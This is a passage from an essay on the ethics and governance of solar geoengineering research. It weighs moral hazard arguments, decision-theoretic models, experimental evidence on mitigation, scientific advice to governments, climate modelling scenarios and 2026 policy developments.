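If research would reduce the chance of strong mitigation to 0.3, its expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30, or 51, and the scientists should go ahead. If it would reduce the chance to 0.2, its expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30, or 44, and they should not. Going ahead and abstaining have equal expected value if research would reduce the chance to about 0.26.

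Research can make things worse overall even if it improves the outcome both when governments mitigate strongly and when they mitigate weakly, because it may change which of these they do. If research causes governments to mitigate weakly when they would otherwise have mitigated strongly, it replaces an outcome worth 90 with one worth 30. Comparing only outcomes with the same level of mitigation misses this effect. Similarly, a driver is safer with a seat belt than without one at any given speed, but seat belts would not make drivers safer overall if they led them to drive much faster.

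With these values, research has the higher expected value if it lowers the chance of strong mitigation by less than 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 percentage points. This limit is the same whether the chance starts at 40% or 80%. If the chance starts below 14%, research is worth doing even if it would make strong mitigation impossible. For example, if strong mitigation had only a 10% chance without research, doing no research would be worth 27, whereas research would be worth 30 even if it removed that chance. The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg reasons similarly in *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies* (2020), arguing that the effect of research on mitigation is "largely irrelevant" because most governments are unlikely to cut emissions much more urgently anyway.

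The weakness of this argument is that governments already cutting emissions slowly could cut them even more slowly. If research led them to do so, and the outcome was worth only 15 even with the technology available, research would be the worse choice no matter how unlikely strong mitigation had been.

It also matters whose mitigation would weaken. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, suggest that "risk compensation" is often a better term than "moral hazard", because the person who takes more risks is often the one who chose the protection. A government that funds research and then relaxes its own emissions cuts is compensating in this sense. Possibilists will not let that government reject the research on the grounds that it expects to relax its own cuts, but scientists still have to count that relaxation against the research.

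Decision-makers should count a lower chance of strong mitigation against research only if the research would cause it. Governments that have already decided to cut emissions slowly may be especially keen to fund geoengineering research. Someone who knew this might put the chance of strong mitigation at 0.2 if they heard that a programme had begun, and at 0.4 if they heard that none had. But if cancelling the programme would not change any government's mind, the lower figure is no reason to cancel it. If the chance is 0.4 either way, research is worth 58 and no research is worth 48.

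### Horty's dominance ought

The logician John Horty based a theory of obligation on the kind of comparison that goes wrong here. In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), he compares the acts open to a person at a given moment under every combination of choices that others might make at that moment. One act dominates another if it turns out at least as well under every combination and better under at least one. On his theory, roughly, a person ought to do whatever all her undominated acts have in common. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, call this Horty's "dominance ought" and distinguish it from the weaker claim that something ought to be the case for a person.

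If governments can choose either strong or weak mitigation, research dominates no research, since it has the higher value under both strong mitigation (100 rather than 90) and weak mitigation (30 rather than 20). So it seems that the scientists ought to do the research. The probabilities don't affect this conclusion, even if research would reduce the chance of strong mitigation to 0.2 and so have the lower expected value.

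Horty could fairly answer that the example does not fit his theory. When people choose at the same moment, the framework requires any act open to one person to be compatible with any acts open to the others (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019, *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*). Governments, however, set their climate policies after the research has begun and partly in response to it. To apply the dominance ought properly, we should list the ways governments might already be disposed to respond.

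| When governments would mitigate strongly | Value with research | Value without research |
|---|---|---|
| Whether or not there is research | 100 | 90 |
| Only if there is no research | 30 | 90 |
| Only if there is research | 100 | 20 |
| Never | 30 | 20 |

Research no longer dominates, because it does much worse than no research if governments would mitigate strongly only without it, which is the concern behind the moral hazard objection. Doing no research does not dominate either, so the dominance ought requires neither choice.

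To choose between them, the scientists need probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments would mitigate strongly in any case, a 10% chance that they would do so only without research, and a 60% chance that they never would. Research is then worth 51 and no research 48, as before. Any chance that research would alarm governments into mitigating strongly counts in its favour. Research is the worse choice only if its chance of weakening mitigation is more than about 14 percentage points higher than its chance of strengthening it.

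Ramírez Abarca and Broersen adapt Horty's theory to people who do not know all the relevant facts, using his puzzle about a hidden coin. A correct bet on how the coin lies wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and not betting wins €5. On Horty's original account, the player ought to gamble, because whichever way the coin lies, one of the two bets beats not betting. She knows this, but it doesn't help her choose between the bets. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore add a subjective "ought", which compares her acts across all the situations she cannot tell apart. None of the three acts is better than another in every such situation, so she has no subjective duty to gamble.

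This is a sensible result if she knows nothing about the coin. But if she had good evidence that it was 90% likely to be heads, she would have a strong reason to bet on heads, even though none of her acts would dominate another. Scientists make a similar bet on governments if they start the research when good use is worth 10, misuse 0 and no research 6. A rule that ignores probabilities treats a 1% chance of misuse the same as a 99% chance.

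### Evidence about how people respond

Several experiments have tested whether people do less about climate change once they learn about solar geoengineering. *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, working paper 2015, journal article 2016) reports one in which 658 Germans each received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which cost €1 each and prevented 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. The group that first read about climate change bought an average of 4.00 offsets per person, the group that also read about stratospheric aerosol injection and its risks bought 4.59, and the group that read a longer text about climate change bought 4.22.

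These differences could easily be due to chance. But after adjusting for factors such as education, a sense of moral obligation and belief in the effectiveness of offsets, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about aerosols led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets, a statistically significant increase. This estimate is less certain than it looks because participants answered the attitude questions after reading the texts, which could have influenced their answers. There was no sign of a decrease, even among people who thought that aerosols would work.

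In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a larger experiment with 2,284 Americans and hid its purpose by including passages on abortion and gene editing. Participants could donate up to 30 pence of the money they had earned. Of those who read about solar geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in two comparison groups. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out an effect of more than 5 percentage points in either direction.

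That is well below 14 points, the most that research in the example could lower the chance of strong mitigation and still be worth doing. But that smaller figure is about whether one person gives a few pence to charity, while the 14 points are about whether governments transform their energy systems.

A similar gap weakens the conclusion of *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). Antoan and colleagues gave some of 2,509 US residents balanced information about the technology and found no effect on average support for policies to cut emissions. The information did make people more inclined to think that climate change could not be solved without cutting emissions. They concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research as long as the public hears realistic messages. Olaf Corry, a scholar of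 climate politics, objected on a geoengineering mailing list that elites are likely to have more influence than public opinion on how the technology affects mitigation. He noted that most Americans already tell pollsters they want faster climate action but are not getting it.

The climate scientist Mike MacCracken replied to Corry that wind and solar power are now so cheap that he does not expect a return to coal or oil. If he is right, governments' mitigation depends mainly on prices, and geoengineering research would do little to change it. Corry answered that energy companies have invested heavily in fossil fuels, still earn high returns on oil and gas, and lobby more effectively than the renewables industry. His answer is a better basis for predicting governments' behaviour than a survey of the public, because it identifies who would use the research as an excuse and why they might succeed.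 But it does not show how much the research would help lobbies that already have plenty of other arguments.

### Predicting that other people will slacken

Even if people do not respond badly to geoengineering, others may expect them to. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes an experiment, published by the same authors in 2022, that tested both how people respond and how others expect them to respond. Volunteers played online in groups of five. Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and would lose them all in a simulated disaster unless they together contributed 160 tokens to prevent it. The fifth player, the "policymaker", had 60 tokens at stake and could not contribute, but could use geoengineering at no cost.

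The geoengineering had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of success, and it either prevented the disaster completely or had no effect. The policymaker knew the exact chance before deciding, while the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used it. Citizens contributed about the same amount whether or not the policymaker used it. However, 99% of policymakers used it when the chance of success was 90%, and only 39% did when the chance was 10%. Andrews and colleagues take this to mean that the policymakers who didn't use it expected citizens to contribute less if they did.

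The policymakers' decision has the same structure as the scientists'. Suppose a policymaker thinks the citizens are 90% likely to raise the 160 tokens by themselves. If her decision doesn't affect their behavior, geoengineering with a 10% chance of success reduces the risk of disaster from 10% to 9%. But if using it would lower the citizens' own chance from 90% to 88%, the risk rises to 10.8%. A policymaker who expected even this small change could reasonably decide against geoengineering, although her prediction would be wrong.

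Andrews and colleagues ran a second experiment in case the citizens had known too much. Half of those playing with a policymaker did not know the possible chances of success, so they could have been wildly optimistic. Another group played without any mention of geoengineering. Citizens in every condition contributed about 50 tokens on average, more than the 40 each needed to prevent the disaster. Those who heard about geoengineering gave very slightly less. The researchers concluded in their original article, *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), that policymakers had held back when using geoengineering would have left everyone better off.

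Surveys have found a similar pattern. Winsberg reports that most people in Britain, Canada and the United States say learning about geoengineering would not make them less willing to cut emissions, but many think it would make others less willing. They may underestimate others' willingness or overestimate their own, and the surveys cannot show which. The game is more informative because the citizens' contributions show that the policymakers were too pessimistic.

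This gives scientists a reason to doubt their gloomiest predictions, but not to assume that governments will behave like the citizens in the game. The citizens had nothing to gain by pretending that geoengineering was more reliable than it was, and no lobbyists were urging them to contribute less. They also knew that geoengineering might fail, and successful research would make failure less likely.

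A more recent experiment suggests that this last difference matters. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how effective solar geoengineering was in a game and how certain players could be of its effects. Players generally mitigated more when geoengineering was available, but they mitigated significantly less as it became more effective and its effects more certain. Those who stood to gain most from it tended to mitigate less, while those it might harm mitigated more to limit its role.

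Most of the earlier experiments asked people to react to a risky and uncertain technology. Scientists do research partly to reduce that risk and uncertainty, so people may respond worse to a successful programme than to the news that one has begun. Scientists should therefore predict how governments would respond to each of the main possible results. Finding a safe and reliable method might be the result that reduces the chance of strong mitigation to 0.2.

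Economic models like those Clark mentions are weaker evidence. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), for example, geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax, but the model calculates the best policy under its assumptions, which does not show what governments will do.

People who deal with governments professionally might predict their conduct better than volunteers in a game. In *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2025) surveyed delegates to international climate negotiations and found them pessimistic about whether the world could govern the technology effectively. The delegates thought that if one country acted alone, others would probably respond with softer measures such as diplomatic sanctions, though military action was a real possibility. These predictions deserve some weight, but nobody has been able to test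 them against events. Even if governments used the technology, its effect on emissions would be hard to measure, according to SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, because nobody could observe what emissions would have been without it.

A scientist might reasonably conclude that research would lower the chance of strong mitigation from 0.4 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.35. Research would then be worth between 44 and 54.5, compared with 48 for no research, so she could not tell from her evidence whether to go ahead.

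### Research that people will misread

Philip Kitcher gave a different reason for scientists to consider how others will react. In *An Argument About Free Inquiry* (1997), he argued that scientists should sometimes avoid a line of research because its audience will misread the results. His main example was research into whether biological differences explain why members of disadvantaged groups, such as women and racial minorities, are less successful on average.

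Winsberg restates the argument, which Kitcher also made in a later book, in terms of expected value. It depends on three claims about society:

1. People overrate evidence for a biological explanation and underrate evidence against it.
2. When people think the evidence for such an explanation has grown stronger, they behave in more racist or sexist ways, but when they think it has grown weaker, their behaviour hardly improves.
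3. The lives of people in the disadvantaged groups get worse or better depending on how others behave towards them.

Suppose a study is equally likely to support the biological explanation or to count against it. If the study supports it, prejudice grows, an outcome with a value of −10. Otherwise, prejudice falls slightly, an outcome with a value of 1. The expected value of the study is then −4.5, even if the scientists carry it out perfectly and report it honestly. Kitcher concluded that scientists ought not to do such research, but he did not want governments to ban it, partly because a ban could make people suspect that the authorities were hiding the truth.

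In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under ordinary conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a person's decision, so it may seem strange that learning something could be worse than not learning it. Suppose a cooling technique has an even chance of working. Using it is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, and not using it is worth 6. Without research, the best choice is not to use it, which gives a value of 6. If research could reveal whether the technique works, a person who would use it only if it works could expect a value of 8, the average of 10 and 6.

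Good's result holds only if the person who wants the information trusts whoever will act on it to interpret it properly. If a government would take any result as permission to use the technique, research would lower the expected value from 6 to 5, the average of 10 and 0. Winsberg distinguishes this danger from the moral hazard objection, which does not depend on anyone misreading the results.

Winsberg replies that Kitcher's claims have no true counterpart in research on stratospheric aerosols. Racism and sexism lead people throughout society to overrate one kind of evidence, and he sees no reason to think that people have a similar bias in favour of aerosols. His reply is plausible for the general public, since balanced information made participants in Antoan and colleagues' experiment less confident that technology could replace emissions cuts. It is less plausible for companies that profit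 from delaying those cuts. They have a motive to cite encouraging results as a reason to cut emissions more slowly, but are unlikely to support faster cuts after discouraging results, which is much the same asymmetry that Kitcher describes.

Winsberg takes seriously the danger that companies will produce biased research. He cites studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Significant toxic effects were found in 90% of the government-funded studies but in none of the industry-funded ones. This difference could be explained without fraud, because the industry's researchers tended to use rats that were less sensitive to oestrogen, which the chemical mimics. Winsberg argues that public support for aerosol research would reduce such bias by bringing the work into the open and encouraging shared standards. If public funders withdrew, governments might have to rely on research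 by people with a financial interest in the results.

This is a good reply to the worry about biased studies, but people can still misuse sound ones. Winsberg describes a 2019 modelling study by Peter Irvine and colleagues, which found that using solar geoengineering to offset half the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide would harm fewer regions, and less severely, than many people had expected. The researchers were considering geoengineering as a moderate supplement to emissions cuts. A minister could quote the result accurately without mentioning those cuts, and better scientific standards would not prevent this.

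The more important difference from Kitcher's case is that aerosol research could do a great deal of good. Kitcher's argument applies only when no likely result would help much. If researchers found that aerosols would disrupt a monsoon, they might prevent a disaster, and if they found a way to avoid the disruption, aerosols might protect millions of people from extreme heat. Winsberg also thinks the gravest political danger is one country using aerosols on its own, perhaps with little idea of the consequences. He thinks shared research would make this less likely by helping countries agree on rules. He gives the example of American and Soviet scientists, whose joint work on detecting earthquakes and explosions during the Cold War made it easier to negotiate treaties limiting nuclear tests.

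Kitcher's argument is stronger against particular studies than against the whole field. It gives scientists another reason to turn down a ministry that wants a cooling estimate only as an excuse for delay. The ministry will announce a high figure and ignore a low one, and neither figure would help anyone use the technology more safely. The scientists could refuse that study and still be right to keep studying the monsoon.

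## Designing research and giving advice when governments may not follow it

When a scientist refuses to give a ministry a cooling estimate, the ministry may ask her what it ought to do instead. If she expects it to follow only the parts of her answer that are convenient, she is in the same position as someone whom Professor Procrastinate asks for advice.

### When the best advice is false

Suppose the professor asks a friend whether she should agree to the review. He knows she would never write it, so it seems clear that he should tell her to decline. Goldman used this kind of case against possibilism. If the friend ought to tell her to decline, presumably she ought to decline, but possibilists say she ought to agree.

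According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson accept that the friend should say "decline" but deny that this advice must be true. The friend, like the professor, ought to do the best he can. Nothing he says will get the review written, so the best he can do is get her to decline. Feldman wrote that sometimes, "to advise in the best possible way, we must give false advice." He gives the extreme example of a contrary child who turns right only when told to turn left.

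The reply works, because a statement can be worth making even if it is false. But the friend would then be influencing the professor with a claim he himself believes is false, while an actualist could say the same words sincerely. The possibilist friend can avoid this by saying "If you aren't going to write it, decline," which is conditional advice that both sides accept.

A scientist has more reason than the friend to avoid false advice, because the friend is advising one person he knows well and her advice will reach many governments. Suppose she thinks governments ought to research stratospheric aerosols and use the results alongside emissions cuts, but expects most of them to misuse the results. She could tell them all that doing the research is wrong, or even that aerosols would not cool the planet, but she would then also mislead the governments that would have behaved well.

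Suppose ten governments ask her whether to start their own research programmes. Three would use the results well, for a value of 10 each, and seven would misuse them, for a value of 0 each. Doing no research is worth 6 for each government. If all ten follow her advice, the average value is 3 if she tells them to go ahead and 6 if she tells them not to. If she says "Do it only if you will use it alongside emissions cuts," and each government honestly applies the condition to itself, the average is 7.2.

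Conditional advice can fail because a government planning to misuse research is unlikely to admit it. If two of the seven pretend to be willing, the average falls to 6, which is no better than if she had told everyone to refrain. So the advice should depend on a condition that outsiders can check. For example, "if you have passed a law that keeps future geoengineering out of your emissions targets" is more useful than "if you are serious about climate change."

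False advice would also stop working once governments came to expect it. Korsgaard's murderer at the door thinks nobody suspects him, whereas ministers know that many scientists distrust them. If scientists regularly adjusted their advice to get the reaction they wanted, ministers would start asking what each statement was intended to make them do.

### Advice with a condition attached

Honest advice to a government that will probably fail naturally takes the form "Cut emissions quickly; if you will not, then...", which states a conditional obligation without withdrawing the main one. A large emitter can still make "you will not" false by cutting its emissions. Because the Marshall Islands cannot cut other countries' emissions, an adviser there can treat the large emitters' failure as part of the circumstances and simply say "prepare." She has recent evidence for doing so. According to the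 University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the UN climate conference in Antalya closed in November 2026 without agreeing its main decision, after the Marshall Islands, the European Union and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels.

It is harder to say what should come after "then". Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, argues that if we must choose between an environmental catastrophe and geoengineering that would do less harm, we ought to geoengineer. He adds that people who research it as a backup while trying to win support for better policies may be blameless. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) sets nearly the opposite condition. The experts it consulted found aerosol injection defensible only alongside faster emissions cuts and with a credible way of ending it.

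One adviser could therefore tell a government that refuses to cut emissions to geoengineer because it will not cut, while another tells it not to geoengineer unless it cuts. The two pieces of advice can be reconciled, because Freiman is discussing people who have run out of better options, and a government that can still cut its emissions has a better option. If it masks the warming while emissions continue, stopping the geoengineering later becomes more dangerous. Sensible advice now might be to cut emissions quickly or, if the government will not do that, to pay for adaptation and independent monitoring of the atmosphere and not to start injecting particles.

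A minister might still take the words "if you will not" as permission to neglect the main duty. The adviser can at least state that duty first and say plainly how much worse the second-best course is.

### What climate models assume about governments

Researchers also have to decide how much failure to assume when they choose which futures to simulate. Most of what scientists know about aerosol injection comes from climate models. Since 2009 the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, or GeoMIP, has compared the results of different models running the same experiments. In a standard "peak-shaving" scenario, emissions fall too slowly to meet a temperature target, and operators inject enough particles to hold the temperature down until greenhouse gas levels fall. All countries cooperate, and nothing interrupts the injections.

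Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* that modellers can leave out political shocks when they study greenhouse gases but not when they study aerosols. Carbon dioxide affects the climate over decades, so a recession or a change of government barely alters the temperature, and even the COVID-19 pandemic had very little effect. Aerosols act within a few years, so if the government running the injections fell, the cooling could end. An unusually bad summer could also bring that government down. Sanderson and colleagues describe five types of future that modellers should consider.

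| Type | Who controls the cooling | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised | All countries together, for a limited time | Little, if everything goes to plan |
| Imperfect cooperation | All countries in principle, amid regional disputes | Technical faults and somewhat weaker emissions cuts |
| Conflict | Rival countries or blocs | Sudden stops, retaliation and coercion |
| Free driver | A coalition that sets the climate to suit itself | Lasting harm to countries outside it |
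| Moral hazard | A reliable global system | Governments stop cutting emissions because the cooling works |

The moral hazard type is easy to overlook because the technology works perfectly, and anyone who judged it by temperature alone would call it a success.

In his 2026 review of *Robust assessment*, the climate scientist Daniele Visioni accused Sanderson and colleagues of attacking a straw man, because modellers had already simulated sudden stops, delayed starts and use by one country alone. Sanderson and colleagues conceded much of this in their reply. They withdrew a warning that idealised scenarios could systematically distort the evidence, and agreed that simple experiments are valuable because they isolate physical effects. But they pointed out that a GeoMIP review had considered and excluded scenarios with "rogue" actors. The remaining gap is narrower than the one they first described,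 but still important. Modellers can calculate the effects of stopping injections in 2060, but their models do not represent what might lead someone to stop.

### One country starts alone

A simple version of the conflict type shows what this leaves out. After several deadly heatwaves, country A unilaterally starts injecting particles in the places and amounts that best cool its own summers. Its rival, country B, depends on monsoon rains. Suppose the injections raise the chance that B's monsoon fails badly in a given year from 10% to 15%.

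In the second year the monsoon fails. If the injections can cause failures but never prevent them, the chance that they caused this one is 5 ÷ 15, or one in three. B's scientists should therefore say that the drought was probably natural. But A has published very little about the injections, B has no instruments of its own in the stratosphere, and B's opposition parties are already blaming A. B's government threatens to destroy the airfields unless the injections stop.

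A now has reasons besides heat to continue the injections. Stopping would look like surrender, and other countries that benefit from the cooling have become dependent on A. If B attacks and the injections stop, the masked warming starts to return. Parker and Irvine's safeguard of keeping spare equipment in several countries is little help if those countries are on opposite sides. A and B are also unlikely to agree on new emissions cuts.

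An idealised simulation with the same quantity of particles might show cooler summers and a modest change in rainfall. The worst harm in this scenario comes from governments' reactions to a drought that the aerosols probably did not cause. Sanderson and colleagues identify such mistaken attribution as a major danger, because governments respond to what they think the injections have done.

Recent exercises suggest that the rivalry is plausible. *Who decides?* (2026), from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, describes three two-day crisis simulations in which thirty-five academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. They never agreed on a framework for governing aerosol injection, and they often ignored the players who represented scientists. To protect their own experiments, some states exploited disagreement about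 where research ends and deployment begins. The organisers had given the players aims and red lines modelled on present-day tensions, so some of the rivalry was there from the start. The simulations show how talks could fail but are weak evidence of how often they would.

Real talks have not gone well either. Young (2024), in *Who Can Govern from a House on Fire?*, recounts two Swiss-led attempts, in 2019 and 2024, to have the UN Environment Assembly arrange an assessment of what is known about the technology. Both failed, largely because of American opposition. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage.

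The scenario gives scientists a strong reason to work on independent monitoring. Trusted measurements might have helped B's government resist the pressure to blame A, and they would be just as useful to countries running a programme together or enforcing a ban. The Centre for Future Generations recommends monitoring for this reason. Research on better aircraft nozzles, by contrast, would help A as much as it would help a well-run international programme.

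### What each kind of planning leaves out

Research that assumes ideal conduct can give a good reason to abandon solar geoengineering. If aerosols did unacceptable harm even under a single careful operator, rivalry between operators would probably not reduce that harm, so researchers could reject the technology without modelling a war. But a good result under the same assumption leaves open who would run the injections, what would interrupt them and whether governments would keep cutting emissions. It shows what governments could achieve, which is useful for criticising them when they do worse, but it does not show that they should have the technology.

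Research that assumes governments will fail also has problems. Governments can fail in far more ways than they can succeed, and analysts who cannot say how likely each failure is may choose the most dramatic. A minister who reads a scenario in which everything goes wrong also learns little about what she could do differently. Studying malicious use can also make it more likely, because defence ministries would be interested in a detailed account of how one country might disrupt another's rainfall. They might well keep it secret, which would add to the suspicion that drives the conflict between A and B.

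The Centre for Future Generations avoids some of these problems by assuming that some things go wrong but leaving the policymakers' own response open. It built four scenarios for 2036 with more than 250 policymakers, scientists and members of the public, and a separate group of 22 experts. All four assume that emissions stay fairly close to their present path. In one, an agreement on restraint comes under pressure. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In a third, misinformation threatens an Arctic research programme. In the fourth, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether the accusation is true. In one exercise, policymakers start from an outcome they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

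This division is sensible for any single government, because it controls its own response but cannot reverse the world's emissions by itself. It would work poorly for all the large emitters together, because they would be treating their own failure as something they could not change.

### Small experiments and large disagreements

Disagreement is sharper when scientists want to release something outdoors. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, do not expect people to settle their ethical differences about the technology, so they set aside whether anyone should research it and ask which experiments would be worth doing for scientists already committed to the research. Even someone who thinks all the research is wrong could accept their conditional answer, because some experiments are still better than others if the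 research will go on anyway.

They start with a risk register, which ranks each uncertainty by how likely scientists are to be wrong about it and how much harm the mistake could do. An experiment should address an uncertainty that matters. It should also be rigorous, safe, useful to climate modellers and open about its methods and purpose. O'Loughlin and Visioni apply these tests to three examples:

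- **Releasing a little calcium carbonate or alumina to measure its effect on ozone.** Scientists know little about this, and a mistake could be serious. The experiment looks worthwhile if laboratory tests cannot answer the question and modellers would use the result.
- **Seeding sea clouds from above to imitate particles falling from the stratosphere.** This would slightly change estimates of how much sulphate is needed, and small volcanic eruptions could provide similar evidence. It does not look worthwhile on the register alone.
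- **Releasing 1,000 kilograms of sulphur dioxide over the Arctic or Antarctic with three different devices.** In their imagined case, earlier studies have shown that the method of release is crucial. The amount is small beside the 100,000 kilograms of sulphate that an Icelandic eruption emitted within hours in 2014, but many people would see the experiment as a trial run for deployment.

The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann object that even small trials could develop technology for someone else to use on a large scale. In a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, they suggested that this could be Musk, Trump or Putin. O'Loughlin and Visioni answer that such criticism overlooks the experiments' purpose, which is to improve climate models. But that purpose does not limit what other people can do with the results. Finding out which device spreads sulphur dioxide best would improve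 the models, but a reckless government could also use the finding to choose its equipment.

It would also help to ask what a government that meant to misuse the results could do with them that it cannot do already. The ozone experiment would probably pass this test more easily than the one comparing devices. The size of an experiment is a poor guide to this risk, because a government can learn a great deal from a tiny release. *Differentiating solar radiation modification field experiments* (a 2026 article by Irvine and others) also finds the usual division into "small-scale" and "large-scale" inadequate, for broader legal, ethical and political reasons.

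In the 2026 version of their article, O'Loughlin and Visioni add public engagement as a separate test. SCoPEx, a failed Harvard experiment, shows why it matters. Young describes how the research group planned to launch a balloon from Kiruna in northern Sweden in 2021. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi people, objected that nobody had consulted them. The project's advisory committee recommended a pause, and Harvard later cancelled the experiment.

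The newer version also returns to whether the research is worth doing. O'Loughlin and Visioni think that rules which reduce bias and build stable scientific norms are a better defence of it than appeals to urgency. But such rules, like the shared standards Winsberg favours, would not stop a government from misusing sound results.

### Programmes and rules in late 2026

Anyone who writes rules for this research has to assume something about how governments will behave, and the field has not agreed on what to assume. More than 250 researchers, campaigners and funders met in Iceland in October 2026, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes them as deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

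ARIA is running a £56.8 million programme, which SRM360 said in 2025 would make it the largest single funder of the field to date. The programme supports several outdoor experiments and uses a form of staged approval. Before funding an outdoor test, ARIA considers the test's scale and safety and whether scientists could get the information another way. This approach relies on ARIA continuing to judge each step on its merits, even when ministers are impatient for a result. Because the conditions mainly concern the experiment itself, they would also do little to stop a safe and informative test whose results a government would use as an excuse for delay.

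A funder could respond to that danger by paying for each new stage of research only while its government was meeting its emissions targets. But research would then stop just when a backup was most likely to be needed. The funder could reduce this problem by applying the condition only to work on equipment for deployment and funding monitoring and research on risks regardless.

The United States government's 2023 research plan had a different emphasis. It included an initial framework for transparency, public engagement and risk management in publicly funded work, according to CSPO's *Engineering our Planet* (2026). Open publication makes sense even when governments are suspicious of one another, although it also gives the results to those who would misuse them. Country B, for example, had more reason to fear the worst because Country A had published so little.

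In September 2026 the private organisation Reflective published a research roadmap, which Gruener (2026) describes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*. It lists 45 research activities and works backwards from a decision about whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly or should rule it out. The goal is clear, but it assumes that governments would accept either answer. A government that wanted the technology for strategic reasons might keep pursuing it even if the research counted against it.

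Some opponents want to bar deployment but still learn about the technology. Young reports that in 2024 a group of African states asked the UN Environment Assembly for a global mechanism to prevent its use and a collection of expert knowledge that every country could consult. Their proposal assumes that governments cannot be trusted to use the technology well but might keep an agreement not to use it. Shared knowledge would help countries notice if somebody broke that agreement. The United States and a few allies rejected the request. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have since argued that the precautionary approach in international law points towards non-use.

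The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, the campaign behind the 2022 letter, also wants governments to stop funding the research. This protects against governments that would misuse public research, but only if private funders and defence ministries stop too. If the countries that respect the halt are the ones that publish most openly, the remaining research could become more secretive. Some American politicians have pursued research bans for other reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes state and federal bans and says researchers should reveal the technology's faults as well as its promise.

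A halt could also leave some countries unable to judge what others were doing. The Centre for Future Generations warns that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position, whether they want to prevent deployment or to allow it. India has started to build its own expertise in response to extreme heatwaves. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* reports that NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, has set up a working group to assess the risks and develop rules. The group's work could help India argue for either a ban or a programme.
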